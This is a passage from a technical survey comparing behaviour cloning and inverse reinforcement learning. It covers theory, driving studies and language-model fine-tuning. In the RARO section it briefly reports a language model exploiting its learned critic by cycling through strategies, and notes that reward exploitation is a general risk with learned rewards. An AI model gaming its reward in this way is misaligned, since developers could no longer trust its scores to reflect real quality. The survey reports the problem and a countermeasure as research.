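For unstable tasks like that one, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case if it sees only the expert's normal traces. Zhang and colleagues change the data by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The traces then show how the expert corrects the resulting deviations. They mix these traces with undisturbed ones, because training only on disturbed runs can shift the learned path. If the dynamics and the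 policies are smooth and the expert's control is stable, the error in use grows at most linearly with T, relative to the error on the mixed data.

This is close to what Pomerleau did with shifted camera images in the early 1990s, except that the corrections come from the expert instead of a formula. Unlike DAgger, the method collects its data only once. On HalfCheetah it did as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly, but recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the clone's performance. The method can't be applied to a taxi company's old records, because nobody can collect them again with noise.

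### A reward for every cloned policy

The results on cloning raise the question of whether reward inference does anything different with the same traces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two approaches are closely related. They studied the maximum causal entropy method and call the policy it produces for a reward "soft-optimal". Let λ again be the noise level, take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and define the reward

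R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

The reward λ log π(a | s), which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write as β log π because they use β for the noise level, is the formula of Cao and colleagues with v set to 0 in every state. If the future is worth 0, Q(s, a) is λ log π(a | s), and the soft value of the state is λ log(sum of π(a | s) over all actions) = λ log 1 = 0. Working backwards from the last step therefore gives every state a value of 0, and the soft-optimal policy is π itself.

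Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss is therefore the same as maximum causal entropy inference over rewards of the form λ log π, on any data set. A researcher who clones a courier's behaviour also infers a reward, although that reward contains no more information than the cloned policy.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Inferring a reward from some class amounts to using maximum likelihood to choose among the policies that are soft-optimal for rewards in that class. With finite data, this holds exactly only if actions have deterministic outcomes, because the maximum entropy method matches totals that otherwise depend partly on chance.

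In the earlier example, a courier chooses between a 20-minute main road and a shortcut that takes 5 or 45 minutes. If the courier takes the shortcut on 20 of 100 trips, the expected average is 21 minutes, but if 11 of those 20 trips are fast, the recorded average is 20.6. A model fitted to match the recorded average takes the shortcut on 12% of trips. Maximum likelihood gives 20% because it uses only the courier's choices. However, when outcomes are random, maximum likelihood can get stuck at a poor solution, which matching the recorded averages avoids if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

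The link to maximum likelihood also led to better guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour considered a reward with d features, a deterministic task and an expert who fits the model. They proved that, once the number of traces n is large enough, the squared error in the feature weights and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's traces and the learner's both fall in proportion to d/n. The divergence measures how much less probable the expert's traces are under the learned policy than under the expert's own. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

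Performance improves more slowly than this rate suggests. If the squared error in the weights falls with 1/n, the error itself falls with 1/√n. Their direct bound on the imitation gap also falls with 1/√n, as in the guarantees of 2004 and 2007, so halving it takes four times as many traces. Cloning has the same d/n rate for the divergence if the policy has a similarly simple form with d features, so neither approach has a general advantage on this measure. Reward inference is preferable if a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning is preferable if a few features describe the policy but no reward in the class produces it.

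Reward inference has another advantage if the true reward is in the class and the learner can plan with the real dynamics. The learner then has to match the expert only on the rewards in that class, not on every action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the gap between learner and expert stays small even in the tasks where Simchowitz and colleagues proved that smooth clones fail. The van's planner would predict that steering further the same way leads off the road.

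Knowing the dynamics also makes a cloned policy more useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that if the expert follows the noisy model, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities can be used as a reward to compare any two policies in the same environment. It gives the same difference in value as the true reward, because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. A delivery company could therefore use a clone of its best courier to rank two routing plans for the city as it is now. If a bridge closes or the discount factor changes, the shaping no longer cancels out, and the company needs the true reward.

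### What a small reward class saves

The two approaches thus differ in how far the researcher restricts the reward class and in whether the learner uses the dynamics to turn rewards into policies. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what these two things save in demonstrations. Their learner doesn't know the dynamics at the start but can practise in the environment without seeing any rewards:

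1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Adjust the reward so that the expert's traces score higher than the learner's runs so far.
3. Keep every model of the dynamics that explains the recorded moves almost as well as the best one.
4. Find the policy with the highest inferred reward under the most favourable of these models, and return to step 1.

At the end, the learner picks one of its policies at random for each run. Let |R| be the number of rewards in the reward class, and scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations needed for a gap of g is

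σ² log|R| / g² + log|R| / g

Here σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward, including variation caused by the environment. For a deterministic expert, cloning needs about log|Π| / g. Unlike the formula for reward inference, this one depends on the size of the policy class, |Π|, and not on the size of the reward class.

Suppose a courier with fixed habits chooses among three exits at each of 1,000 junctions. A clone that treats every junction separately has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, so log|Π| is about 1,100. If the courier minimises minutes + v × euros, and v has one of 100 possible values, log|R| is only 4.6. The table compares the two formulas for g = 0.05. When travel times are random, it takes σ² as 0.25, its largest possible value. The table also includes a clone that chooses among 100 simple rules.

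| Cloned policy class | Travel times | Cloning | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate choice at each junction | Certain | 22,000 | 92 |
| A separate choice at each junction | Random | 22,000 | 550 |
| One of 100 simple rules | Certain | 92 | 92 |
| One of 100 simple rules | Random | 92 | 550 |

This gives a precise meaning to Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is a "succinct" description of a task. The base-2 logarithm of a class's size is the number of bits needed to pick out one member. Specifying one of the 100 values of v takes about 7 bits, while specifying a separate choice at every junction takes about 1,600 in total. The demonstrations have to supply these bits, so a shorter description requires fewer demonstrations. If the class contains only one reward, the learner needs none.

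The saving in traces comes from the dynamics as well as the reward. A researcher with a map could compute the best policy for each of the 100 values of v, then clone the courier by picking the policy that best fits the traces. This policy class also has 100 members, so cloning would need as few traces as with the simple rules. Without a map, the learner has to collect that information by practising. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the amount of practice grows with the complexity of the possible dynamics. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bound also relied on known dynamics.

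Random travel times make reward inference harder because the learner has to estimate the expert's average total, and a lucky or unlucky record can distort that estimate. Cloning a deterministic expert avoids this problem because it only requires copying the expert's actions. Cloning is therefore the better choice when the expert follows a simple fixed rule in a complicated and unpredictable environment.

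These figures are the numbers of traces needed for a guarantee, and fewer might work. For reward inference, Li and colleagues' lower bound on demonstrations is smaller than the guaranteed number by a factor of log|R|, and a similar gap remains for cloning. The evidence that cloning needs more data is stronger for tables with a separate entry for every state and step. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Rajaraman and others that, for such tables, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states without practice or known dynamics. The guarantee for reward inference also assumes that the class contains the true reward. If the courier avoids left turns, a small class built only from minutes and euros leaves that reward out.

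Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method on three simulated walking tasks. The table shows average scores over three training runs.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Adversarial imitation (2016 method) | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

Another recent adversarial method, which doesn't learn the dynamics, scored slightly higher on Walker2d (4,238) but only 2,014 on the humanoid. Learning a model of the dynamics therefore seems to matter most on the humanoid, the hardest task. But these scores don't test whether choosing the reward from a small class reduces the number of demonstrations needed, because the inferred reward came from a large class, neural networks, and behaviour cloning involved no practice at the task.

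## 2022 to 2026: road users and language models

In simulated tasks, researchers can score a learner on the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward of a real driver or writer, so studies of human behaviour compare predictions with what people did, or ask a judge to rate the results.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred route preferences from 110 million recorded trips on a worldwide road network with 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next segment. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type.

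For route planning, inferring a reward has a practical advantage over behaviour cloning. The right turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of cloned turns needs a separate entry for every destination, while one table of rewards works for them all. If a network had 200 million road segments, each leading to three others, the reward table would hold 600 million numbers and the cloned policy 200 million times as many. A neural network that cloned turns could share information between destinations, but it would have to run at every junction of every requested route. Rewards can be stored in a database, and a fast search algorithm can use them to find the best route.

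Maximum entropy inference considers every possible route to the destination, which is slow on a map of this size. Barnes and colleagues therefore used it only for the first H steps of a route and assumed that the driver takes the best route from there. With H set to 10, their method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum entropy method. They suggest that people may also weigh nearby alternatives carefully and only approximate the rest of a trip.

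The worldwide model's best route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of test trips. The fastest route matched on 38.9%, and the best route by travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched on 42.8%. The reported 15.9% gain over the hand-tuned method is relative, equivalent to about 7 percentage points. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in only nine metropolitan areas, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

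In the same nine areas, they compared different reward classes for car trips.

| Reward | Numbers to learn (worldwide) | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate value for every link in the network | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate values | 360 million | 50.3% |

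Most of the gain came from the separate values, so the best reward was far from the succinct description Ng and Russell had in mind. It had more adjustable numbers than there were training trips, although a penalty like theirs pushed many of them to zero. Some of these numbers corrected the map instead of describing a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive value for that road. If someone closed the gate, the model would still send drivers there. Accuracy fell when the researchers used one region's reward in another.

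The choice of algorithm mattered less. With the largest reward class, the new method reached 50.3%, maximum entropy inference 50.1% and a Bayesian method 49.9%. Barnes and colleagues call such differences statistically significant, but their threshold was a p-value of 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05. Margin-based inference, which makes no allowance for mistakes, reached only 46.8%.

In the study, inferred rewards beat hand-tuned ones, but they were not compared with a cloned policy. The drivers were also using Google's navigation at the time, so the records mix their own preferences with the app's suggestions.

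### Predicting the next few seconds

An automated car needs to predict where a nearby vehicle will be a few seconds from now. Most predictors are clones, meaning neural networks trained to reproduce recorded paths. Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *GoIRL*, put an inferred reward in front of such a network:

1. Lay a grid over the area around the vehicle. A neural network gives each cell a reward, using the lanes, the drivable area, other vehicles and the vehicle's recent movement.
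2. Use maximum entropy inference to find a policy for moving between cells, and sample 600 rough paths from it.
3. Use a second network, trained by supervised learning, to turn the rough paths into a few smooth trajectories with probabilities.

They tested this on two public collections of city driving. Argoverse has about 206,000 training examples and is used to test predictions of the next 3 seconds, while nuScenes has about 32,000 and is used for the next 6. Each predictor outputs several trajectories, and the errors below are for the one closest to the path the vehicle took.

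| Test | Measure | Best cloned predictor | GoIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse, single models | Error at the endpoint | 1.19 m | 1.17 m |
| Argoverse, combined models | Error at the endpoint | 1.15 m | 1.13 m |
| Argoverse, combined models | Average error along the path | 0.77 m | 0.78 m |
| nuScenes | Average error along the path | 1.02 m | 0.86 m |

GoIRL leads by 2 or 3 centimetres on Argoverse, though a cloned predictor has a slightly lower average error there. Its lead on nuScenes is clearer. But an earlier reward-based predictor, which took the road layout from an image instead of a network of lanes, had an average error of 1.45 metres on nuScenes, worse than all the clones in the comparison. How a predictor represents the road therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it infers a reward. A supervised network produces GoIRL's final trajectories, so GoIRL is a hybrid of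 reward inference and cloning.

Pei and colleagues also tested the argument that an inferred reward still applies when the environment changes. They marked part of a junction as undrivable to simulate a roadblock. GoIRL switched to the remaining routes, while a predictor trained by behaviour cloning, which was also given information about drivable areas, kept predicting a path through the block. This is consistent with the argument, but they show only individual scenes and give no success rate.

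Forecasts of 3 to 6 seconds leave little time for copying errors to build up, but developers who test automated cars in simulation need artificial drivers that behave realistically for longer. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) used adversarial imitation instead of cloning on recorded highway traffic. All the simulated drivers shared one policy so that they could learn while reacting to one another.

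### Merging as a game

When two drivers approach a merge, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, fitted a level-k model to recordings of such merges. Its level-0 drivers treat the other car as stationary and maximise immediate reward, and drivers at higher levels occasionally make mistakes. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. The algorithm repeats three steps:

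1. Compute each level's policy for the current weights.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to estimate each driver's level from their recorded actions.
3. Adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable.

Tian and colleagues trained their model on 30 merges, tested it on 15 others, and compared it with two simpler baselines. The first assumed that every driver reasons exactly one step deep. The second assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance and treated the other driver's path as known.

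| Model | Correct decisions to yield or go | Average distance from the recorded path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred depth of reasoning | 93% | 10.9 |
| One step for everyone | 73% | 17.4 |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | 24.0 |

With 15 test merges, these percentages correspond to about 14, 11 and 9 correct, so the advantage over the second model is about three merges.

The inferred preferences also depended on the assumed game. With flexible depth, the driver with the right of way seemed to care mainly about progress and comfort, as if leaving safety to the merging driver. When the model assumed one step for everyone, both drivers in the same recordings seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. At least one of these accounts must be wrong about the drivers' preferences.

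These studies don't show which approach is best overall in 2026, because none of them compares all three on the same traffic. Reward inference has the best evidence for whole routes, though it was compared only with hand-tuned costs. For forecasts of a few seconds, a hybrid narrowly outperformed pure cloning in 2025. For merging, modelling limited reasoning worked better than simpler models of interaction, but Tian and colleagues did not compare it with cloning.

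### Fine-tuning as cloning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This fits the Markov decision process directly. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and then often fine-tune it on example answers, by minimising the sum of −log π(next token | text so far). Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is behaviour cloning.

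Training a language model to imitate expert text has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. During training the model continues an expert's text, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. Practice helps less than it does in driving, because a model that can only append tokens can't return to the expert's text. But the dynamics are known exactly, so practice needs only computing time and a reward.

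That reward can come from people's comparisons of answers. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model r learns to predict the choice, usually with the formula

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(answer 1) − r(answer 2))))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts that people prefer it 73% of the time. Each comparison includes a rejected answer, so the learner has data on what people consider worse.

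Demonstrations contain only good answers, so methods that infer a reward from them often use the model's own answers as the contrast. The reward then reflects whatever distinguishes the expert's answers from the model's, which could be quality, length or style. Demonstrations are often easier to get than pairwise comparisons, because many experts have already published answers that nobody has compared. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists verifiers, which check whether an output is correct, as another source of training signals.

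Wulfmeier and colleagues found a way to infer a reward from a fixed set of examples, without generating any text. They add one term to the cloning loss:

loss = −log π(a | s) + λ × r(s, a)², where r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)

Apart from the scale, r is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy. The value v comes from the raw scores the network gives to possible next tokens. Adding the same number to all these scores raises v but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the network can store a value without changing its output. The penalty links the probability of each token to the values before and after it. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

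They tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on summaries, maths problems and translation. The method performed slightly better than cloning and gave more varied answers. For the largest of their T5 models, one update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for cloning, and generating new text for practice would have added another 1.82 seconds. In a test on a smaller model, this practice made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Adversarial imitation was harder to use because it needed a cloned model as its starting point and was very difficult to stabilise on another model, PaLM 2.

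They also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked the quality of the answers. For a version of the method that includes some practice, the rank correlation with standard automatic scores was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. For cloning, it was close to zero on all three. The figure for maths is probably low because only the final number counts towards the score. These correlations are for answers that the model already gives, and a policy trained to maximise the reward might find very different answers.

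### A critic that learns from expert answers

Cloning runs into another problem when expert answers leave out the reasoning behind them. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them, which is impractical to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this sum by learning a reward for the final answer only. Their method, RARO, is a form of adversarial imitation in which one language model plays both roles:

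1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. As the critic, it compares this answer with the expert's and decides which one is the expert's, or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert, and the policy earns one for being mistaken for the expert. A tie earns each of them part of the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model for both roles, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

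For a fixed reward r, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If good answers earn 1, all others earn 0 and β is 0.5, a model that started with 20% good answers would end up with 65%. This is maximum entropy inference with the starting model's habits in place of an even distribution.

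Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24), general maths problems and poetry. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations for the puzzle. It also judged the poems, and the table shows how often it chose the model's poem over the expert's. The puzzle results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the others are for one with 7 billion.

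| Training | Countdown | Maths | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Cloning the answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Cloning with added explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On the Countdown puzzle, the learned critic was almost as useful as a program that checks the answer. Plain cloning made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at maths. But the cloned model learned to answer without reasoning first, so the gap between it and RARO reflects the benefits of both reasoning and the learned reward. Cloning with added explanations is a closer comparison, although the starting model wrote the explanations and they may have been poor. RARO also trained on many answers that the model generated, and on Countdown it needed more training steps than reinforcement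 learning with a verifier. Cai and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

The critic stays useful after training, unlike an ordinary discriminator, which ends up rating everything equally. Using the critic to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths from 41.3% to 53.6%.

The policy also learned to exploit the critic by cycling through a fixed set of strategies. The critic tended to lose its ability to detect old strategies as it learned to detect new ones. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without this store, the smaller model's accuracy on maths fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with cloning (35.7%). Exploitation is a general risk with learned rewards, because a reward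 model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest.

Even with the store, the rewards still oscillated when the 7-billion-parameter model trained on poetry. The critic could also give high scores to very different answers at different points in training, and extracting a short, stable list of its criteria remains an open problem. RARO is therefore stronger evidence that reward inference can train a good policy than that it can discover what experts value.

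### Is judging simpler than writing?

Developers often get better results by training a reward model on a set of comparisons, then using it to train the policy, than by training the policy on the comparisons directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, is a direct method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. It is not obvious why a reward model should help, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and training the policy with it adds no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

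They first proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Every policy π corresponds to a reward, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for demonstrations. Here that reward is the sum of log π over the tokens of an answer. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards of this form, then fitting a reward and optimising it with an entropy bonus gives the same result as fitting the policy directly.

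The experiments did not match this ideal. Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family to write summaries, using a set of human comparisons, and kept the two routes as similar as possible:

1. For the direct route, train the policy on the human comparisons with DPO.
2. For the indirect route, train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network plus one extra layer that outputs a score.
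3. Have the policy write 25 summaries for each text, rank them with the reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
4. Train the policy on these new pairs with the same DPO algorithm and settings.

GPT-4o then judged the summaries. The indirect route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap was roughly constant across training set sizes.

Several explanations did not fit the results. The indirect route did not get more training steps. It was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, because a second round of training with the reward model also improved a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o. Nearly tripling the number of texts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if practice worked simply by supplying more examples.

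The remaining explanation is a version of Ng and Russell's succinctness claim. Judging a summary may be simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less data. The reward model then finds a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rules, while direct training has to search through all policies. Swamy and colleagues compare this with a maze, where a learner can learn what counts as success just by seeing that reaching the exit beats everything else, but needs data on the best direction at every point to learn the policy directly.

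Two findings suggest that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Reward models that scored whole summaries also predicted unseen human choices more accurately than models that built the score token by token, as a policy does.

Swamy and colleagues then removed the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words. Writing two words takes almost no planning, so a rule for judging the summary translates almost directly into a rule for writing it. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. A model has to know the reference to judge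 by this score, so it could write the summary by copying the reference.

| Task | Is judging simpler than writing? | Gain from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | Apparently yes | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | Hardly | About 1 point at most |
| Matching a reference summary | No | None |

In the reference test, more direct training still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

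This is the most direct test of the succinctness claim so far. In Li and colleagues' formulas, reward inference saves demonstrations when the reward class is smaller than the policy class. Here the reward and policy models were neural networks of about the same size, so the formulas predict no saving. The advantage seems to depend instead on how simple the true reward is and on whether training tends to find simple rewards first. It also depends on the learner being able to turn the reward into a policy, which is easier for text because the dynamics are known.

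The test has several limits. It used comparisons instead of demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues argue that their reasoning applies to both. All the experiments were on summarisation. In the two-word test, GPT-4o wrote the pairs, chose the winners and judged the results, so the source of the preferences changed along with the length. Swamy and colleagues did not directly measure the complexity of the reward or the policy, and they present their explanation as the one they failed to refute. Their explanation predicts that the gap should vanish with enough data, because the comparisons would then fully determine the policy. The gap did not shrink even with the full data set, and they infer that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had.
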